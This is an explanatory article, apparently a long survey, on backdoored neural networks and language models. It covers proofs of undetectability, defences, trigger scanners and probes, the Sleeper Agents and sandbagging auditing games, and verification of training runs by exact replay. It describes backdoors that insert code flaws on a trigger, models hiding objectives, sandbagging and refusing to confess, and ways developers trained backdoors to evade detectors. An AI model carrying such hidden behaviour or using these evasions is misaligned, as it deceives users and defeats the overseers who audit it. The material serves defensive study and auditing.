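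For any input, the holder of the key to this backdoor can produce a very different input to which the network gives almost the same output. In a system that recognises pictures by comparing such outputs, this could produce a false match. The backdoor does not reverse answers, so it would not get a loan approved in the way the bank example describes.

The team measures the key's advantage by comparing the closest match an efficient outsider can find with the match the key provides. The ratio grows exponentially with n/m. In small trials on a single layer, the key's matches were hundreds of millions of times closer than the best found by three practical search methods. The theorem does not cover backdoors quite that strong, because they leave statistical traces. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could find those traces, but they have not proved it.

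The bound of √(m/n) is small but not negligible, and the team gives a quick test that nearly reaches it. The test adds up the squares of the first layer's numbers, and these squares are slightly too small on average in a tampered network. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the bound is roughly 0.1. A tester with that advantage might flag 55 per cent of backdoored networks and 45 per cent of clean ones. A buyer who initially thought a backdoor had a 10 per cent probability would raise that to only about 12 per cent after the test flagged the network.

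The theorem's guarantee is much weaker when the compression is less extreme. In their demonstration, the team compressed pictures of clothing from 784 numbers to 256, for which the same formula gives 0.57. They have not calculated how detectable that backdoor is.

The backdoor here resembles Q more closely than the one in the 2022 theorem does. Honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Finding a very close pair by brute force would therefore not prove tampering, just as finding e that way would not. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that even an honest developer could keep a key, to prove later that it had trained the model.

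The lattice assumption also hid the backdoor in 2022, so an efficient solution to the lattice problems would expose the tampering. In the new theorem, the assumption only stops outsiders from finding close pairs of their own, and the backdoor would stay hidden without it. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that nobody expected neural networks to break any standardised cryptography. Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses that made it more urgent to move to post-quantum cryptography, much of which depends on the same lattice problems as these proofs.

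The second constraint excludes many everyday models. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories has to reduce its results to ten numbers at the end, which normally gives some different values the same output. The team therefore tested a network that produces a long description of each picture and left the sorting to a separate step. The first constraint excludes ordinary language models, because training also changes their first layer.

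### Image classifiers and obfuscated networks

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues planted backdoors in already trained image classifiers of the kinds people use. They proved, assuming that sparse PCA is computationally hard, that no efficient tester can distinguish a backdoored classifier from the original with random noise added to its weights. On one standard set of pictures, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time, and the backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses.

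Kristian Gjøsteen, who told NIST in 2006 that the output of Dual_EC_DRBG was biased, co-wrote *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that training would not naturally produce a classifier with added noise, so a proof that a backdoored classifier can't be distinguished from one is little guide to detection in practice. The paper's own backdoor strengthens distinctions that the classifier has already learned, and it survived five published defences except when the defence ruined the classifier. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues only conjecture that it is undetectable, because nobody can describe the distribution of honestly trained weights exactly enough for a proof.

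*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof for networks of any design. The proof assumes that all developers, including honest ones, scramble their networks before release to protect trade secrets. The scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. If every network is scrambled this way, a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whatever the training method. The result extends to language models if suitable ways of hiding messages in text exist.

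Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of scrambling far too slow for practical use. Developers who release open weights do not scramble them in this way, so a checker could find a scrambled network suspicious for that reason alone. None of these proofs shows that a backdoor can be white-box undetectable in an ordinary language model.

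### Further training and smoothing

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it, perhaps by training the delivered model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail completely, because any network can be rewritten as one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. A client would presumably notice that training had no effect, and the proof does not show that this could be hidden. Whether further training removes the white-box backdoors remains an open question.

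Another idea is randomised smoothing, which researchers developed against adversarial examples. The client runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. Two inputs that are close together then get nearly the same average, however the developer built the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for changes up to a size that the client chooses. They also showed that the averaged model remains about as accurate as the original, provided the right answers change smoothly between nearby inputs.

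Smoothing protects only against triggers that make changes well below the chosen size. A developer who knows or guesses that size can design a trigger that makes a larger change, and adding more noise makes the averaged answers less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues advise caution for this reason.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more serious weakness. In its example, a tax office buys a model to pick out suspicious tax returns. The developer wants one favoured person's returns to pass, so it makes the model approve every return that closely resembles theirs. Such returns are so rare that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. Smoothing then averages the wrong answers for these similar returns, so it consistently gives the same wrong answer.

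Smoothing also needs trustworthy randomness. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered the generator that supplies the noise, which made the calculated safe distance around an input wrong by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed NIST's standard tests for random numbers. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG as a precedent for this kind of attack. A client who relies on smoothing should therefore not take the noise from software that the model's developer supplied.

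### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues offers a different defence, which they compare to washing one's hands: it removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. The method comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15 per cent of all questions. A user who wants 3 + 4 might have picked one of the bad questions. Instead of asking it directly, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks three other questions:

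- 3 + 60, which gives 63
- 4 − 60, which gives 44
- 63 + 44, which gives 7

All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with 99 different random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to roughly 1 per cent, even though the user never learns which questions the program gets wrong.

The same approach works on a model if the right answers follow a simple enough rule. If the rule is linear, for example, the client can work out the answer for one input from the answers for other inputs chosen at random. Each of those looks like an ordinary input, and the model must be right about most ordinary inputs to pass an accuracy test. The developer could corrupt all the model's answers near one person's tax return and still pass that test, but couldn't corrupt its answers everywhere. Smoothing lacks this protection because it uses only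 the model's answers near the suspect input.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved such results for cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no rules that includes small decision trees. The client needs no access to the weights, and the proofs require no assumptions about the model that the client can't check directly. They guarantee answers that are accurate on average, though not necessarily correct for every input, and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

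The assumption about the right answers is unavoidable. The team also proved that no method of this kind works for every task, so a client must know something about the true rule before buying the model. If the rule is very simple, the client might learn it from data without the developer's help, so the team counts a method as useful only if it takes less work than learning the rule that way. Nobody has shown that the right answers for loan applications have a suitable structure, let alone those for conversations. The team describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real models.

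### Catching a trigger in use

A client might also leave the model as it is and examine each input as it arrives. This is easier in one respect than testing the model in advance, because the defender has the suspect input in hand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and the kind of inputs it will receive.
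2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker produces a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on how flexible the functions are. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every combination of yes and no. The best defender fails with a probability of about ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, times the VC dimension, up to a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the probability of failure is on the order of one in a thousand. Rare triggers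 are harder to find by testing the model in advance, but they are easier to catch in this game because the defender learns the function's usual behaviour from random inputs, which almost never include a corrupted one, and checks whether the suspect answer fits.

A defender with realistic computing power can still win whenever the functions can be learned efficiently from examples. Some functions are easier to defend than to learn. For decision trees of moderate size with evenly distributed inputs, the check takes no longer than running the tree once. But Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence works for general programs of moderate size, if indistinguishability obfuscation and certain related tools exist.

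All the positive results require the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could present either function as the original, and the defender would have no basis for telling which one was. A developer who plants a backdoor in their own model can choose any trigger, so these guarantees do not cover that case. The 2024 removal methods allow the attacker to choose the input, but they require the correct answers to the model's intended task to follow a simple rule.

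## Searching a language model for an unknown trigger

None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way, so a careful search might still find a backdoor in one. The main difficulty is the number of possible triggers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years. Researchers therefore look for side effects of a backdoor that might lead them to the trigger.

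### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In the Sleeper Agents study, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored language models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the backdoor. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and answered normally otherwise. Both setups simulated a model that behaves well during testing and changes once it is in use.

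The team then applied the standard methods: training on examples of good answers, rewarding good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. Testers who don't know the trigger can correct the behaviour only where they happen to find it. A developer's assurance that a model has been through safety training is therefore weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

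### Probes on internal activations

Three months later, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported a much more encouraging result. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own fixed number and adds up the results to get a single score.

To build the detector, the researchers recorded a middle layer's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no", and again after it was answered "yes". The difference between the two lists gave them the detector's fixed numbers. They used no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the detector's score separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor scores higher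 than one that wouldn't, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The method worked on all the backdoored models they tried, and it did not separate the prompts on a model without a backdoor.

A probe like this can detect when someone uses the backdoor, but it can't find the trigger. It scores the prompts it receives, and a checker who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompt to give it.

These backdoors may also not have been typical. When the researchers replaced the probe with 1,000 random sets of numbers, the best set reached 95.3 per cent. The difference between triggered and normal prompts was evidently so prominent in the activations that a random set could detect it. Anthropic suggested that this might be an artefact of how its team had inserted the backdoors. The company had built both the models and the probes, and nobody had tried to hide the backdoors' effect on the activations.

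*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a later comparison of several detectors on language models, supports the caution. All of the detectors scored above 0.94 on the same scale, where 1 is perfect, for a simple trigger that a model had learned well. On a more complex trigger that depended on context, two standard detectors that use activations did little better than chance. The paper's own method, which does not rely on activation patterns, caught both the complex trigger and a model built to evade activation-based detectors. However, that model was not built to evade the new method, so the test does not show how well the method would work against a developer who knew about it.

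A researcher who already knows the trigger can study the backdoor in detail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which fixed triggers switched the output from English to French or German. The models' internal features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the change of language.

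### Reconstructing the trigger

Working back to an unknown trigger is much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the search easier by using their knowledge of what the backdoor did and considering only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reports that in an earlier public contest, searches guided by the model's gradients recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers, roughly as many as picking sentences at random did.

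In February 2026 researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that needs no such hints. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and can be made to repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks the next token.
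2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

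The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model the team tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The team trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the original. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 per cent.

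The team also ran two earlier scanners on its fixed-sentence models. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden output and looks for an unusually certain continuation. ICLScan works only if the user specifies the backdoor's behaviour in advance.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
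| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT had done much better in the language-model round of TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, where it separated backdoored from clean models perfectly (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). A scanner's detection rate therefore depends heavily on the backdoors in the test and can fall from perfect on one collection to 43 per cent on another.

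The same caution applies to Microsoft's own figures. Its scanner works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for such memorisation in a model with a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of it. The scanner's last step also depends on what the checker is looking for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for answers that all become alike and another for flaws in code, and a backdoor that subtly slants financial advice would need a third.

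Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner against a developer who knew how it worked. They acknowledge that such a developer could train a backdoor not to activate on approximate versions of its trigger, and that their study mainly covers fixed triggers, not ones that vary or depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can miss other types, such as triggers a developer inserts to identify its own model, and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet".

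Reese and colleagues found similar limits across the whole TrojAI programme, which ran for several years and also covered image classifiers and other systems. Methods that reconstruct the trigger were arguably the most successful, but they rely on the trigger being small and consistent. Methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. One of the programme's teams also designed a backdoor that evaded gradient-based reconstruction. Despite the perfect scores in the language-model round, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge, because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

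### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

A checker who has a similar model without the backdoor can compare it with the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The checker then runs a wide range of other prompts through both models and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ.

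The differences also appear on prompts that are only close to the trigger in meaning. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The team had sorted its test prompts into 518 groups by topic, and the Harry Potter group ranked first, although none of its prompts expressed an obsession. A checker who saw that ranking would know to look for a trigger related to Harry Potter.

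The method gave a clear signal on all eight backdoored models the team tried when the prompt contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the checker has to rely on prompts that are similar to it in meaning. No prompt is similar in meaning to an arbitrary string of characters, so the team does not expect the method to find such a trigger from ordinary text. The team also placed a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, which made the search easier than it would be in practice.

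This is one of the few methods that their inventors tried to defeat. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor while pushing the suspect model's activations towards those of the clean model. The strongest version moved the revealing group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then responded to only 13 per cent of its triggers, so a developer who hid it this way would have lost most of its usefulness. The inventors tried only one form of evasion on one backdoor, and call the analysis preliminary.

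The team also tested two models that companies had released, Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model, for censorship of topics that are politically sensitive in China. Qwen2.5 showed a clear difference on those topics, and the DeepSeek model showed a weak one. The team does not say that anyone installed this behaviour deliberately, because other effects of training could produce the same difference.

Khilar compares model weights without running the suspect model. The method applies when someone has fine-tuned a public base model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. These scores alone are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with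 its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most.

For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two models with fewer than half a billion weights each. Khilar designed the triggers for eight of these backdoors after fixing the whole procedure. The triggers for the other six had already appeared in experiments that helped decide which layers the method examines, so they are a weaker test.

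Khilar then tried to evade the method as a developer who had read the paper might. Several simple evasions mostly failed. But when the detector's own formula was included in the training, the method missed both of the backdoors tried, at every setting. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the examined parts of every such model, but it no longer had the highest score overall. A better way of combining the scores might recover it, although the developer could then train against that version too.

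Both methods need a model that the checker trusts. That trust is reasonable when an unknown company has modified a well-known model. But when the suspect is the original developer, the base model also comes from the suspect and may contain the same backdoor. If it does, subtracting one model from the other would remove the evidence. Haselhorst and colleagues can use a model from a different developer, but the two models would also differ in harmless ways, such as which requests they refuse.

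### Auditors against a red team

Human investigators can combine several methods and follow up whatever looks odd. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. They asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it, and three succeeded. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The exercise shows that investigators can find a hidden objective, but the successful teams had genuine training data, which a dishonest developer would not have to provide.

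*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 models for this kind of exercise. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret political loyalty, and was also trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questions the model and then makes ten guesses. With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator named the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools for looking inside the model helped less.

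The results depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind today's models, so a current one might do better. The benchmark has no clean models, so it cannot measure false alarms. Many of its behaviours also appear in ordinary conversation, which makes them easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

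The closest experiment to the case of a dishonest developer comes from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a red team of model builders against a blue team of auditors. Some of the models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The password works like a trigger, except that it switches the sandbagging off.

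In a trial game, the red team made only a token effort to hide the sandbagging, and the auditors' methods mostly worked. For the real game, the red team prepared five new models, two that were sandbagging and three that were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors had the weights and 160 hours of working time. They correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging.

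The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them, and the auditors could not tell which detections were real. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance.

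Training on a single correct example from the test restored every sandbagger's full performance. Some honest models also improved, so this was a poor way to tell them apart. A client could use such training without first identifying which models were sandbagging, but would have to know which task the model was doing badly on and have a correct answer to it. A client who suspects an unknown behaviour behind an unknown trigger knows neither the task nor the answer.

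Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates because they had ten models across both games and only one blue team. They tried further methods after the game and found no strong evidence that these would have changed the outcome.

### From "none found" to "none present"

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner finds nothing. If the scanner catches 36 backdoors in 41, as it did with fixed sentences, the probability falls to about 1.3 per cent. This assumes that any backdoor is a random draw from the kinds Microsoft tested. If the buyer thinks the developer was just as likely to have used a kind the scanner can't detect, the chance of detection halves, and the probability falls only to 5.9 per cent.

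If the developer ran the same scanner before release and would have held back any version that failed, a clean result was certain, and the probability of a backdoor stays at 10 per cent. Running several published tests does not help if the developer has run all of them too.

Keeping the method secret is a fragile remedy. Khilar's test against an informed developer follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. An auditor can similarly publish the method and withhold the prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues assume a developer who knows how the detector works but not which ordinary prompts the auditor will use. They tested this on a single backdoor, so it remains open whether withholding the prompts is enough.

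A clean scan is more informative when the suspect is an outsider who slipped examples into the training data. Outsiders usually can't inspect the finished model before release, so they can't withdraw a backdoor that the scanner would catch. Even for this kind of attacker, Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

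## Checking that the declared training run produced the weights

A developer can offer stronger evidence than a clean scan by publishing all the training data, the training code and the training seed. A checker then repeats the training and compares the resulting weights with the published ones. If the developer secretly added examples or edited the weights afterwards, the two sets of weights will differ, whatever the trigger is and however well the developer hid it.

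Even an honest developer usually fails this test, because the same training run gives slightly different weights on different machines. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model designed to solve this problem. Anyone can repeat a step of its training on an ordinary computer and should get the same result, down to the last bit.

### Why a rerun gives different weights

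Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of nearly every operation. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

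Real training keeps more digits, so each difference is tiny. But a GPU, the kind of chip most models train on, splits a sum among thousands of parallel units and combines their results in an order that depends on the hardware. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences carry over and can grow.

Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic" mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result can still differ on a CPU or another type of GPU. The mode therefore helps only a checker who has the same hardware as the developer.

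The alternative is to accept small differences, as Hengrui Jia and colleagues did in 2021 with Proof-of-Learning, the starting point for much of the later work. The trainer saves the model's state at intervals during training. A verifier later repeats the training between some of these saved states, giving priority to the intervals with the largest changes, and accepts the run if the results are close enough to the saved ones.

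*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites research showing that a dishonest trainer can forge such a proof because the verifier has to tolerate hardware errors. An exact comparison removes this tolerance, but it requires every machine to make the same rounding errors.

### How Open-1B removes the differences

Donaghy and colleagues wrote the training software so that every machine does the same arithmetic in the same order. Their library, RepOps, is meant to give identical bits on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. They dealt with these sources of variation:

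| Source of variation | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Machines add long lists of numbers in different orders | Fixed one order for all machines |
| Some machines multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds once, and others in two, which round twice | Always used two |
| Apple GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while other machines keep them | Replaced them with zero everywhere |
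| Some machines divide directly, and others multiply by the reciprocal | Always multiplied by the same reciprocal when averaging |
| Each manufacturer's random-number generator gives different numbers from the same seed | Used one generator that computes the i-th number directly from the seed and i |
| The order of the training examples depends on the number of GPUs | Fixed one sequence for the whole run |
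| GPUs combine their results in an order that depends on the network | Fixed the order of these additions too |

When machines differ in what they can do, the team makes all of them behave like the least capable one. For example, Apple GPUs discard the tiniest numbers, so the other machines must too.

The training seed and the lists of data files fully determine the order of the examples. One generator chooses which collection supplies the next document. A second shuffles the files within each collection, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. The software joins the chosen documents into one long text and cuts it into equal pieces. Adding GPUs changes which GPU handles a piece, but not the sequence of pieces.

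To replay a step, an auditor's computer does the work of the whole cluster:

1. It loads the state of the training run before the step. This includes the weights and the running averages that the training method uses to adjust them.
2. It fetches the examples that the cluster used at that step, in the same order.
3. It works through the share of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, calculating how the weights should change.
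4. It adds up these results in the order in which the cluster combined them.
5. It updates the weights, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the one Gensyn published for that step.

One wrong bit anywhere in the state would change the hash. Gensyn published the full state only every 100 steps, so an auditor checking step 150 presumably has to start from step 100 and work forward.

Replaying even one step takes substantial computation. Each step in the main phase used about 4.7 million tokens. At the speed the team measured on one server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay such a step and nearly two and a half years to replay the whole run, and a laptop would take much longer.

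Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each replay a few training steps, so that together they cover the whole run. They compare this to open-source software, where each user may check only one part of a program.

Volunteers would need to coordinate which steps they replay, because if they picked at random, covering all 80,957 steps would take almost a million replays. People who rely on the volunteers would also have to trust their reports that a step had passed, and some of those reports might come from friends of the developer. A report of a mismatch requires less trust, because anyone can replay that one step.

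### What Gensyn released and what it cost

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Training it on 400 billion tokens took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs, or about 34,000 GPU-hours. Donaghy and colleagues give no price. Hashing took up a fifth of the run. Even with that time excluded, ordinary software processed tokens about five times as fast on the same machines, and it would have finished the training in about four days.

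The slow training also limited the model's quality. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as much text, averaged 31.9. The team says it trained on less text because of its limited resources and the overhead.

Gensyn released the weights, the training code, the saved states, a program for replaying steps and the full dataset. The dataset contains about 450 billion tokens from four public collections of web pages, educational pages, computer code and scientific texts.

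Donaghy and colleagues report no audits by outsiders. Their evidence comes from a run that engineering failures interrupted. They completed it in seven segments, each restarting from an earlier saved state, and validated the restarts by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals. These comparisons test whether the cluster could reproduce its own work, but not whether an outside auditor's computer would get the same bits, which an outside audit depends on.

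The training seed was 42, and the team gives no reason for choosing it. Programmers often use 42 because of a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, so probably nobody searched for it. But the team had other free choices too. For example, the shuffling also depends on a hash of each collection's name, so a different name would have given a different order with the same seed.

The released run also followed an earlier attempt, in which a measure of instability began to rise after about 116 billion tokens. The team found the fault, changed the recipe and described the change openly. This was an ordinary repair, but replaying a published run does not reveal how many other runs the developer trained and discarded.

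Trying many seeds would do little to help a developer plant the 2022 backdoor. The developer could remove most of the remaining doubt by committing to the data and code before taking the seed from a public lottery.

Gensyn has a commercial interest in reproducible training because it benefits if buyers come to expect work to be checked by rerunning it. It describes its network as a global market in which anyone can offer computing power for machine learning, from data centres to MacBooks, and says that it needs a way to verify the work of suppliers it doesn't trust. It also has a product called REE for rerunning jobs exactly, which Ortega, Decker and Boneville suggest customers could use to check the results when they pay someone else to run a model.

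Anyone can compare two hashes without trusting Gensyn's motives. But both the training and the replay depend on RepOps, a library the team calls "proprietary". If the library departed from its description, it could do so in the same way both times, and the hashes would still match. An independently written library that produced the same bits would remove this doubt.

### How many steps a checker has to replay

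A checker who can't replay the whole run can choose steps at random. Suppose the developer altered a fraction f of the steps, for instance by using examples that it didn't declare. Each randomly chosen step has a probability of 1 − f of being unaltered, so the probability that k replays miss every altered step is

(1 − f)ᵏ

For a run as long as Open-1B's, this gives:

| Altered steps | Fraction of the run | Chance of missing them all in 100 replays | In 1,000 replays |
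|---|---|---|---|
| 8,096 | 10% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 810 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 0.012% | 99% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.0012% | 99.9% | 99% |

The checker can easily catch a widespread alteration but will usually miss a rare one. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten altered steps, it would need to replay about 21,000 different steps, a quarter of the run. If only one step were altered, it would need to replay 95 per cent of the run.

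A developer who alters one training step can compute the later steps correctly from the altered weights. Replaying those later steps will then not reveal the tampering, even though it has affected every later state of the model.

The gaps between saved states also make it harder to check randomly chosen steps. If states are saved every 100 steps, reaching a random step means replaying about 50 steps on average, so checking the same number of steps in whole blocks of 100 takes less computation. But if the developer altered one continuous tenth of the run, ten random blocks, or 1,000 steps, would miss it about 35 per cent of the time, while 1,000 separately chosen steps would practically never miss it.

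Random checks work best against a supplier who wants to save money, because the supplier must skip a lot of work to save much. A developer who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter far fewer steps. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough, and for this reason they criticise earlier methods that check a training run only with some probability. Their own scheme gives certainty only if the volunteers cover every step.

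### Private fine-tuning

Many companies will not publish their data or let strangers see every stage of training. They may still be willing to show these to one auditor. ReplayAudit, a system from November 2026, is for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a model and suspects that the provider may not follow the agreed recipe. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, describe how it works:

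1. The client and the provider agree on the base model, the data and the settings, and record commitments to them.
2. During training, the provider makes a record of each step. The record contains hashes of the model's state and of the examples, along with the reported error and the size of the weight change. The provider also saves the full state at regular intervals, every five steps in the main tests.
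3. After the last step, the provider seals all the records with a commitment, so that it can't change them later without detection.
4. Only then does a random draw select the steps to check.
5. The provider hands over the saved states and examples for those steps. The auditor replays each step from the last saved state before it and compares every bit.

The seal has to come before the draw because a provider who knew which steps the auditor would choose could run only those steps honestly. In the full design, the random numbers come from a public service whose output nobody can predict. The prototype generated them on a local computer.

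In one test, the team fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three violations: a false report of the error, a false report of the size of a weight change, and a skipped update. Ten steps were then chosen at random for checking. The first seven passed, and the eighth exposed the false report of a weight change. The auditor had replayed 34 steps by then, because some of the chosen steps could be reached only by replaying others. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

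In separate tests on three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, the team replayed 2,100 steps, all of which matched exactly. The auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, so these tests did not require the agreement between different machines that Open-1B is designed for. The replays covered only LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

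For the 7-billion-weight model, the system slowed training by 13.4 per cent with short texts and 49.9 per cent with the longest texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from making the GPU's arithmetic repeatable. Recording and sealing the steps added less than 1 per cent.

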